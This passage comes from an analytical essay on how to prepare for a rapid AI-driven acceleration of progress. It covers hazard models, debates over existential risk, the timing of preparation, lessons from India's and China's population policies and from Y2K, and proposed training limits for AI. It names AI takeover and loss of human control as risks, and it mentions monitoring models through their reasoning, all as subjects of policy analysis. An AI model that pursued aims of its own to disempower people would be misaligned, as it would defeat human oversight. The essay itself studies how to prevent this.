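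Diminishing returns would cancel much of that growth. On standard estimates of their strength, research effort has to rise about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep that pace, or another 29-fold over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 600 times as much research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI progress does not speed up further AI progress, effort rises ten-million-fold.

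So this acceleration would not require an intelligence explosion, let alone a finite-time singularity. But it does depend on extra researchers still being useful when there are already enormous numbers of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in a footnote that credits Trammell, try a formula in which extra researchers stop being useful much sooner, because some experiments can't start until others finish. With this formula, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear.

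"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925–2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if events kept their normal pace but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

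MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions of such a decade "grand challenges". They count any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, a much lower bar than existential risk. The table lists some of the dangers they name. Its last column is a rough judgement of whether each is mainly a state or a step hazard.

| Challenge | Example | Kind of hazard |
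|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with aims of their own disempower people | Both |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | Mostly state |
| Concentrated power | A ruler replaces soldiers, who might refuse orders, with loyal machines | Mostly step |
| Lock-in of values | A regime staffs itself with copies of one unchanging AI | Mostly step |
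| Digital minds | Companies create huge numbers of AI systems that may be able to suffer | Both |
| Space | The first country to mine the solar system outgrows all others | Mostly step |
| Competition | Countries that skip safety checks pull ahead of those that do not | Both |
| Damaged public reasoning | Persuasive AI makes people believe falsehoods, or distrust good advice | Mostly state |

They add dangers nobody has thought of yet, and the chance of missing out on great benefits, such as cheap ways to verify treaties.

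MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. They do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace. A higher yearly risk would not necessarily mean a higher total risk, because the dangerous period might also be much shorter.

### When precautions take as long as before

The total risk depends heavily on whether precautions speed up along with the inventions. Suppose again that the hypothetical century has a total hazard of 0.5 if nobody reduces it, and that all of it is step hazard. Given a hundred years, society removes 80% of the hazard through laws, treaties, vaccines and hard experience, which leaves a hazard of 0.1 and a risk of about 10%. If the same inventions arrive in ten years and society has time to remove only 20%, the hazard is 0.4 and the risk is about 33%.

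The inventions are the same in both cases, and the entire increase comes from lost time. In the earlier formula, a fourfold rise in total hazard at ten times the speed corresponds to a ζ of 1.6.

With pure state hazard, the fast decade looks safer because its total hazard before precautions is only 0.05, and removing 20% of that leaves a risk of about 4%. But the weapons remain after the decade ends. If the precautions still take a century to complete, people will live with the most dangerous inventions for another ninety years without full protection.

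Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example of this, in which the hazard rises with technology and falls with the square of elapsed time, as it might if safety came only from slow social learning. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard over all future years is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

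Real precautions fall between these cases. AI could speed up vaccine design, but some delays come from human procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

Extra time helps only if people use it well. Gan models an AI company that can use its computing power to serve customers, make AI more capable or do safety research. Gan starts from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI if the company moves at full speed, taking 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that outdoes top experts. In one of Gan's policies, the company studies safety first, then follows the same path up to a year late and uses its spare computing power for more safety research.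 In the model, this lowers the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits.

That policy removes about 94% of the total hazard, but the figure depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. A year's delay used only to serve customers would instead add a year of state hazard.

### Could growth pay for safety?

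Faster growth might also make people more willing to pay for safety. When people are poor, giving up a tenth of their income is painful. As they get richer the sacrifice hurts less, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this into a model in which a planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption:

h = c·A^α·x^β

A is again the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. x is the share of A that they do consume, and c sets the overall level of danger. α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly consuming a smaller share lowers it. If β is larger than α, society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety.

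In this model the hazard rises and then falls as society gets richer. Economists call such a path a Kuznets curve, and some types of pollution have followed one. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer. If it does, faster growth leads people to pay for safety sooner. The model therefore implies that even someone who cares only about survival should often welcome general technological progress.

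The benefit is small in their example, where the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, giving humanity a 65% chance of surviving forever. Skipping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. According to the abstract of a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

That benefit also depends on today's hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses much lower figures for some existing dangers. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. That is 0.001% a year, a hundredth of the rate in the model, so waiting ten years for safer AI would add only about 0.01 percentage points of risk from nuclear war. It also estimates that each year of delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1%, but it is hard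 to say how anyone could know this.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is a good reason not to treat stagnation as safe, but it gives little support for welcoming a sudden break. It assumes that all technologies speed up equally and that governments always choose the best safety policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computing much more than fields that require slow experiments, and governments tend to react late even to slower changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and that the effect of speed on step hazard is ambiguous.

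### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), faster growth is the reward for accepting the risk. Suppose that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and that society can stop using it for further growth at any time. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ hazard rate

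The right-hand side is 10%/1%, or 10. Jones starts the left-hand side at about 6, because people in rich countries value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in it. This ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The last column of the table covers a literal singularity, in which a single gamble makes incomes infinite if it succeeds.

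| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Income multiplied by | Total risk accepted | Largest risk worth taking for infinite income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% | 8% |

With γ at 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop after less than five years, and even infinite wealth would not justify a one-in-six risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate and describe values up to 2 as standard, so the choice between 1 and 2 is disputed.

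The calculation changes if AI also lengthens lives, because people would then be weighing years they might gain against years they might lose. Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept any risk below 50% to double the years they had left. A planner who also counted future generations would accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

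These results depend on having only two options, using AI at a fixed risk or doing without it. If society could get the same growth a few years later at half the risk, it would be wrong to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction now, whatever the value of γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that all the danger in Jones's model is step hazard, so speed doesn't change the total risk in the model.

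### Why planning for the likeliest future misleads

All of these estimates assume that a break happens. A planner who thinks a break is unlikely could still miss most of the danger by ignoring them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a break, which would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and an 80% chance of no break, with a risk of 0.5%. These numbers are invented too. Then

total risk = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2% + 0.4% = 2.4%

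A break has only a 20% chance of happening, but it accounts for five-sixths of the total risk. The median future has no break, so someone who planned only for that future would estimate the risk at 0.5%, about a fifth of the 2.4% total. Halving the risk in a future without a break would lower the total by 0.2 percentage points, while halving it in a future with a break would lower the total by 1 point.

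In this example, the break accounts for most of the risk as long as its probability is above about 5%. Whether AI is heading for an intelligence explosion remains unsettled, but the evidence hardly supports a probability that low for a large acceleration of some kind. The 10% risk assumed if a break occurs is more doubtful. If that risk were only 1%, the break would account for a third of the total, and the ordinary future would deserve more attention.

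Even if a break accounts for a large share of the risk, money spent on preparing for it won't necessarily do the most good. Some of the danger may be impossible to reduce in advance, while a cheap measure against an ordinary pandemic could help whether or not the break happens.

### Is the present unusually influential?

If a break is near, people alive now may have more influence over the long-term future than almost anyone before or after them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the "hinge of history" because people can now destroy themselves and have not yet spread beyond one planet.

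MacAskill doubted this in a 2020 essay. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, a randomly chosen century has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. The evidence for the present century would have to be extraordinarily strong to overcome those odds, and people are prone to think their own time is special. He also argued that influence has tended to grow with knowledge. Someone in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have had little idea how, and people in 2300 may think the same of us. If so, it might be better to save resources for them than to spend now.

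However, the present century is not a random one. Karnofsky calculates that economic growth can continue at today's rate for at most about 8,200 years, so at most about 82 of the 10,000 centuries can have fast growth, and this is one of them. If the most influential century is likely to be one of fast change, the chance that it is this one rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82, before counting any evidence about AI.

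That is still far from showing that this century is the most influential, but the second- or tenth-most influential century would also justify a great deal of effort. MacAskill's point about knowledge is harder to answer, because it is a reason to wait even if the present matters a lot. But it fails if a break settles the outcome before later, wiser people can act.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing extinction risk is often less valuable when the risk is higher, contrary to what many people assume. If the risk is high in every century, humanity will probably not last long, so surviving this one is worth less.

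In the simplest version, every century people survive is equally valuable and the risk r is always the same. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to survive 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Thorstad uses a 20% risk this century as an example of pessimism, and at that rate the expected total is only five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1% of five centuries, or 0.05 centuries, and removing the whole 20% would be worth only one century.

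| Extinction risk | Value of cutting this century's risk by one point, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 0.05 |
| 1% in every century | 1 |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% per century | 100 |
| 20% in each of ten centuries, then 0.01% per century | 13 |

So high risk now makes prevention enormously valuable only if the risk will soon be very low. Thorstad questions the idea that risk is high now but will soon be very low, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis. One argument for it relies on the Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that in an early version of this argument the danger came from consumption, when the worst risks come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology the source of the danger, and they believe their current model avoids the objection.

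A break could shorten the dangerous period without reducing the total risk. If danger comes with inventions, humanity has the same chance of surviving ten centuries' worth of them whether they arrive over ten centuries or one. That chance is about 11% if each century's worth carries a 20% risk. A break would help only if something afterwards kept the risk low.

Lock-in might reduce long-term risk by keeping dangerous weapons out of reach permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a government could preserve its aims by copying the same AI officials forever, or how rivals could build machines to enforce a treaty that neither side could later abandon. Settling other star systems might also help, since a single disaster would be less likely to reach them all.

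This answers Thorstad in principle, but the risk has to become extremely low. A hazard of 0.01% per century means a catastrophe once in a million years on average, and no human institution has lasted for even a hundredth of that time. The same tools could also lock in a cruel regime, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Lock-in therefore makes this century's outcome matter for longer, provided that people also avoid extinction.

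### Do tiny probabilities take over?

Thorstad's critics could reply that they do not need to be confident in a safe future. In the table, prevention is 2,000 times as valuable if a time of perils ends after this century as it is if risk stays high. Even if the first scenario had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, it would account for about two-thirds of the expected value of prevention.

Such reasoning makes many people suspicious. If the future could contain 10^30 lives, a one-in-10^20 chance of saving it would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Anyone with a vivid enough story about the far future could then claim unlimited resources. Probabilities that small are also impossible to estimate. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, a planner can learn nothing from a result that depends on a one-in-10^20 event.

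The charge is fair against arguments that work only when the stakes are astronomical. But the case for preparing for a break does not have to rely on such stakes, because the probabilities under discussion are not tiny. In a survey of AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Those estimates are opinions without a track record, but even if they were ten times too high, the risk would be larger than many that governments spend heavily to prevent.

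The difference that a single project makes can be tiny. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,300 lives on average, counting only the 8.3 billion people alive now and not future generations. At $1 million a life, far less than rich countries use when they assess safety rules, the project would be worth $8.3 billion.

Jones has used the same kind of valuation to consider how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, the subject of a 2025 paper listed in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, a typical US figure, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

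A planner can therefore test any proposal by counting only its benefits to people alive today. If those benefits justify the cost, the dispute over astronomical stakes does not affect the decision. If the proposal is worthwhile only because of trillions of future lives, the case for it depends on the time of perils hypothesis and on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

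## How should one decide when neither the break nor its date is certain?

Even when a break accounts for most of the long-term risk, a planner may still be unsure whether to act this year. Money spent preparing now may be wasted, and waiting saves it unless the break arrives without notice.

### Prepare now or wait for a warning

Let p be the probability of a break, c the cost of preparing for it, and D the damage that preparation would prevent. If a break is coming, let w be the chance that a warning arrives early enough for people to prepare after it. A planner who prepares now pays c whatever happens. One who waits pays nothing if there is no break, c if the break comes with a warning, and D if it comes without one:

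expected cost of waiting = p·w·c + p·(1 − w)·D

Preparing now is better when c is below this figure, which rearranges to

c(1 − pw) < p(1 − w)D

With a 20% chance of a break and damage of 100, in whatever unit, the limits are as follows.

| Chance that a warning comes in time | Highest cost worth paying now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 |

Two planners can therefore agree on how likely and how harmful a break would be but disagree about whether to spend 5 on it today, because one trusts the warning more.

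A reliable warning can also be worth paying for. Suppose that preparing costs 10. If the warning works half the time (w = 0.5), waiting costs 11 on average, so the planner should prepare now. If better monitoring raises w to 0.9, waiting costs only 3.8 on average, which is 6.2 less than preparing now. The monitoring is therefore worth up to 6.2, even though there will probably be no break. But if preparing costs only 2, the planner should prepare now in either case, so better monitoring is worth nothing.

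The value of w depends on the countermeasure as well as the break. With two years' notice, a measure that takes one year can start after the warning, but a law that takes five years cannot. For the law, w is zero, and the most one should pay now is 20. Slow measures therefore have to start first, even if they are no more important than fast ones.

The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that preparation always works. If false alarms trigger preparation in half of the futures without a break, waiting is less attractive because someone who waits often ends up preparing anyway. With w at 0.9, the limit then rises from 2.4 to 4.8. If there are no false alarms but preparation prevents only half the damage, both limits in the example fall by half, to 5.6 and 1.2. A w of 0.9 is also optimistic for many systems, given how late and faint the warning signals from lakes and ocean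 currents have been.

### When is the work worth most?

Preparation usually takes years of work, and its value depends on when people do it, as Ord discussed in a 2014 essay about existential risk. Distant threats are hard to assess, so someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another risk was more important, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

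Some kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Changing course saves more effort the sooner it happens. Training is useful for the rest of a career. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research with many stages, each building on the last, also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure of this case. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building skills, money and supporters, and leave most of the specialist research for later.

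Events since then partly support Ord. Nobody had built a large language model by 2017, and much of the detailed safety research of 2014 therefore concerned machines unlike today's. But Ord also relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Some forecasters now give much earlier dates a substantial chance. If such AI arrived in 2028, specialists would have had 14 years from 2014 instead of 26, and anyone who had put off the research until the 2030s would have been too late.

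*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) explains why the possibility of an early date should have counted for more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a reasonable guess is that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of research is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of research as on one that will receive 1,000. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its safety by then, so each person's work matters more. Preparing for an early date also falls entirely to people working now, since those who come later can only help prepare for a late one.

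Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula comparing work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that:

value of early-date work ÷ value of late-date work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

S stands for the soon case and L for the later one. For each case, p is its probability, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. Estimates by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had medians of 0.22 for p_S/p_L, 1.5 for n_S/n_L and 10 for r_L/r_S. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work for the early date was about three times as valuable as work for the later one, although the early date was less than a quarter as likely.

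That version assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher for good. In that model, an early start helps the late problem too, and late-date work is about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates also varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with the highest. At most eight people supplied each number, so the argument for extra weight is more convincing than any particular multiplier.

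The extra weight also has a limit. If success is worth the same at either date and returns diminish in this way, the total work for each date should be proportional to its probability. If an early date has a 20% chance and a late one 80%, the best split is one to four. If the late date is going to receive ten times as much work as the early one, all additional effort should go to the early date until the ratio falls to four. After that, additional effort should be split one to four.

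### Spreading effort over many dates

Ord added Cotton-Barratt's point to his own essay as a major reason for starting some specialist research early. Twelve years later, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he recommended planning for the whole spread of dates. He used the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of transformative AI arriving during the current American presidential term at 28%, during the next at 35%, during the one after that at 13%, and later at 24%. On that forecast, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

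Ord warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them because experts cannot rule it out. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't treat the other 80% as permission to do nothing. He also thinks that waiting for certainty would leave time only for crude, hurried responses.

A long project can be worth doing despite a fair chance that it will come too late. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If the chance were 60%, it would keep 40%, which might still be better than the alternatives. Ord's median date was still 2038 in August 2026, according to an interview published by Wiblin. Ord believes that governments and universities do too little about early dates, while people who already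 work on AI risk may be betting on them too heavily. Both could be true under the rule of proportion, since each group has to consider what everyone else is doing.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, adds that the answer depends on what someone can contribute. Experienced researchers can start immediately, and they probably achieve most by preparing for AI research to be automated within a few years. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well at such short notice, and donors can let their resources grow. At 10% to 25% a year, the range the note gives for the growth of the effective altruism movement, these would grow 2.6-fold to 9-fold in a decade. The note therefore suggests that money does the most good if AI arrives closer to ten years from now.

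The same note estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than by the end of 2027, because institutions would have more time to prepare. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the later case would then be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. That estimate depends on contestable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it, so it is much harder to accept than the distinction between people who can act at once and money that can wait.

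### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

All these calculations need probabilities, and people often cannot agree on any. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for such cases called robust decision making, which is described in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013). The people affected by a decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run one plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They use statistical analysis to find the conditions under which the plan fails, and the planners change the plan and test it again. They are looking for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

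RAND used the method to test the 25-year plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The agency had decided in 2005 to pump 75% more groundwater and recycle seven times as much water, without considering climate change. RAND counted the plan as a failure if costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures tested. Nearly all the failures came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, less water soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

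RAND then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and take further action whenever the gap passed a threshold fixed in advance. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also started some recycling and storage earlier, which reduced the failures to 25. So about 90 of the 95 failures it avoided came from being able to change the plan later, and the rest from doing more at the start.

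These results come from a model in which the adaptive plan works because water shortages develop slowly. Reviews every five years would be of little use against something that doubles every four months, because it would double 15 times between reviews. For a fast process, reviews have to be frequent and further action has to be ready in advance.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) accept the method's motive, which is that a policy that looks best under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities the evidence allows. But they ask whether the method avoids relying on probabilities. A plan's failure in 30 out of 200 futures is informative only if the 200 are a fair sample, and counting them equally comes close to calling them equally likely. If the analysts had added 100 rainy futures, the plan's failure rate would have fallen without any change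 to the plan. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer, but it shows that the choice of futures needs defending as much as a probability would.

Analysts who use robust decision making often measure a plan's regret, meaning how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. In the act-or-wait example, preparing now costs 10, so its regret is never more than 10, while waiting has a regret of 90 if the break comes without warning. A planner who wanted to keep the largest regret small would therefore prepare, even if the chance of a break were one in a million. So someone still has to judge which futures are probable enough to include.

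Planners can also reintroduce probabilities explicitly. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of climate policy in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert worked out which probabilities would make it worth adding technology subsidies to a carbon tax. People who disagree about the probabilities can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

Nobody yet knows whether the method leads to better decisions in the long run, because RAND developed it around 2000 and the policies it is meant for play out over many decades. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that studies of its success have examined how decision-makers use it and what they think of it, not whether it improves their decisions. The case for the method rests mostly on the reasoning behind it, as does the case for its rivals.

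### What population control cost

Acting on a mistaken forecast can harm people as well as waste money. In the 1970s the governments of India and China used force to slow population growth after the world's growth rate had peaked.

India's sterilization campaign took place under the state of emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in 1975. According to *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Home Affairs, the central government set a target of 4.26 million sterilizations for 1976–77, and officials carried out 8.13 million, three times as many as in the previous year. A later commission of inquiry received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

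The campaign also damaged trust in public medicine. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) compared Indian states and found that people now use public clinics less where the campaign was harshest. Overall, 44% of households use these clinics, and an average level of excess sterilization lowers use by about 19 percentage points. To separate the campaign's effect from older differences between states, Sur used their distance from Delhi, because the prime minister's son Sanjay pushed the programme hardest in the north. Distance from Delhi could be related to other things that affect health care, but Sur found no link with earlier sterilization rates, population growth or income. The policy also failed to achieve its own aims. The World Bank's *India's Population Policy*, which supported lower fertility, judged that the family planning programme had suffered a major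 setback during the Emergency and that new initiatives would have to wait for some time.

Fear of population growth was a large part of the motive for the coercion, and Sur calls it the primary reason. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, a history based on the commission's archive, argues that the government saw sterilization as a technical remedy for poverty. Foreign lenders and governments had also pressed India toward sterilization, and *India the Emergency and the Politics of Mass Sterilization* reports that President Lyndon Johnson withheld food aid in 1965 until India agreed to offer incentives for it. The belief that steady growth would keep people poor was enough to cause this fear, even if population was not heading for a singularity.

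Projections influenced policy more directly in China. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) traces the one-child policy to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist who adapted the methods of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. Song persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly everyone to one child was the only solution. He and a colleague calculated that the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women went on having three children each. But Chinese fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three in about a decade, so the projection assumed that a rapid decline had suddenly stopped.

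*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) gives the projections a smaller role. China's leaders wanted income per person to grow faster and were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's figures gave them a scientific-sounding reason. The two accounts are fairly compatible if politics created the demand for tighter limits and the projections helped make them extreme. In 1983 alone, China carried out 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions. Yet fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s without falling much further.

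Researchers still disagree about how many births China's restrictions prevented. *Challenging Myths* calls the official figure of 400 million "entirely bogus". It notes that in 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits, the average fell from 36 per thousand people to 22 by 1998. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, used the same 16 countries to estimate that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 without any restrictions. With Vietnam as the comparison, the figure was 360 million.

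If Goodkind is right, China's restrictions achieved much of what their designers intended and caused part of the slowdown in world population growth. But they account for only a small part of the gap between forecast and outcome. Adding 520 million to today's 8.3 billion gives fewer than 9 billion people, while the 1960 formula gives more than 30 billion. Goodkind also cites calculations from 1985 showing that a gentler policy, with a two-child limit, later marriage and longer gaps between births, could have met the government's target of 1.2 billion people by 2000.

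### The year-2000 repairs

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several years finding and fixing these programs, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

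Sceptics point to countries such as Italy that started late, spent far less and had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software, and that many of their systems came from foreign manufacturers who had already corrected them. Some remaining faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

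Both sides may be right about different systems. A small shop could wait for its till to print the wrong date and then have it fixed, so checking every till in advance was probably wasteful. A bank could not recover so easily if its records were corrupted overnight. Finding out how much of the money was well spent would require comparing repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind, but few organisations were willing to leave critical systems unrepaired.

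The programmers who prepared for the Y2K bug knew its exact date and could test the danger by setting a computer's clock forward. A planner facing a possible break in AI progress has neither advantage. Even so, the absence of a disaster didn't settle whether the programmers had been right to act. A planner who successfully prepares for a less certain break should expect the same argument afterwards.

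### Do reversible measures need less evidence?

The harm from a mistake was much smaller in the case of the computers. At worst, organisations wasted money and ended up with newer software, whereas most of the people whom India sterilized could never have another child. This suggests that planners should demand less evidence for measures they can undo. Let G be the net gain from a measure if the break comes, and L the loss if it does not. Acting is better than not acting when p·G is greater than (1 − p)·L, or

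p > L/(L + G)

Suppose three measures would each bring a net gain of 80 if the break came.

| Measure | Loss if no break comes | Probability of a break needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to undo | 2 | 2.4% |
| Costs 20, none of it recoverable | 20 | 20% |
| Does lasting harm | 100 | 56% |

A planner who thinks a break has a 10% chance should take the measure that is easy to undo and reject the other two. In population policy, this rule would have favoured offering contraception and schooling, which benefit people whether or not the forecast is right, and ruled out forced sterilization unless the evidence was overwhelming. But the rule works only if decision-makers count the harm to other people, and Indian officials instead counted each sterilization as progress towards a target.

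The computer repairs show that "reversible" is slightly misleading. Nobody could get the $300 billion back, yet the repairs did little harm beyond their cost. The formula uses the size of the loss if the forecast is wrong, and being able to undo a measure is one way to keep that loss small. A planner should also add up the losses across measures, since fifty measures that each lose 2 will together lose 100.

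A measure can also be less reversible than it looks. Sur quotes a survey from the time that found Indian health workers had quietly told hesitant people the operation could be undone. China lifted its one-child limit in 2015, but Goodkind projects that the effect on population will double by 2060, because the people who were never born would have had children of their own. So it is safer to ask how long a measure's effects would last than whether a government could repeal it.

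Mogensen and Thorstad describe a method that the operations researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed in 1972 for measuring how well a first decision keeps options open. The planner lists every acceptable final outcome and calculates the share that would still be within reach after that decision. If there are 40 acceptable outcomes, a decision that leaves 30 of them open scores 0.75, and one that leaves 10 open scores 0.25. The measure has the same weakness as counting futures, since it treats every acceptable outcome as equally likely to be the one people need.

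The rule gives no general reason to prefer waiting, because waiting is also irreversible if a break would remove the chance to prepare. By delaying a measure that takes five years to work, a government closes off an option, just as it would by acting too soon.

The rule also undervalues measures that work because they are hard to undo. Two rival countries may each agree to give up a dangerous technology only if neither can easily leave the agreement. A treaty that either side could cancel within a week could be abandoned with little loss if the danger proved imaginary, but it would give little protection if the danger was real. Making such a measure easier to reverse lowers G as well as L, and the planner has to estimate both.

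## What would preparation consist of?

During a response lag L, a process with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). People can prepare by slowing the process, which lengthens T, or by responding faster, which shortens L. They can also limit the damage in case the response fails, and settle some decisions before anyone has to make them in a hurry.

In this formula, slowing the process and responding faster have the same effect. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of two years, the process grows 64-fold before the response takes effect. Lengthening the doubling time to eight months cuts that to 8-fold, and so does shortening the lag to one year. Doing both cuts it to 2.8-fold. In practice they differ a good deal, because slowing AI development usually requires the agreement of competitors, while a government can shorten its lag alone.

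### Slowing the process

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data, he also proposed a way to slow AI development (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, and further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

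Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed their own version on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported it, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each one. They too suggested pretraining loss as the measure. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

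Any agreement would have to come quickly, because at OpenAI's recent pace, its models could within months reach the level at which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities.

Companies would also have to measure loss the same way. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers usually report the average loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss on each one. If one company's models used 30% more tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.90 would become 0.69 without any improvement in prediction. A limit of 0.70 would then stop a model of roughly GPT-4's quality. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, since companies could measure loss per character, for example.

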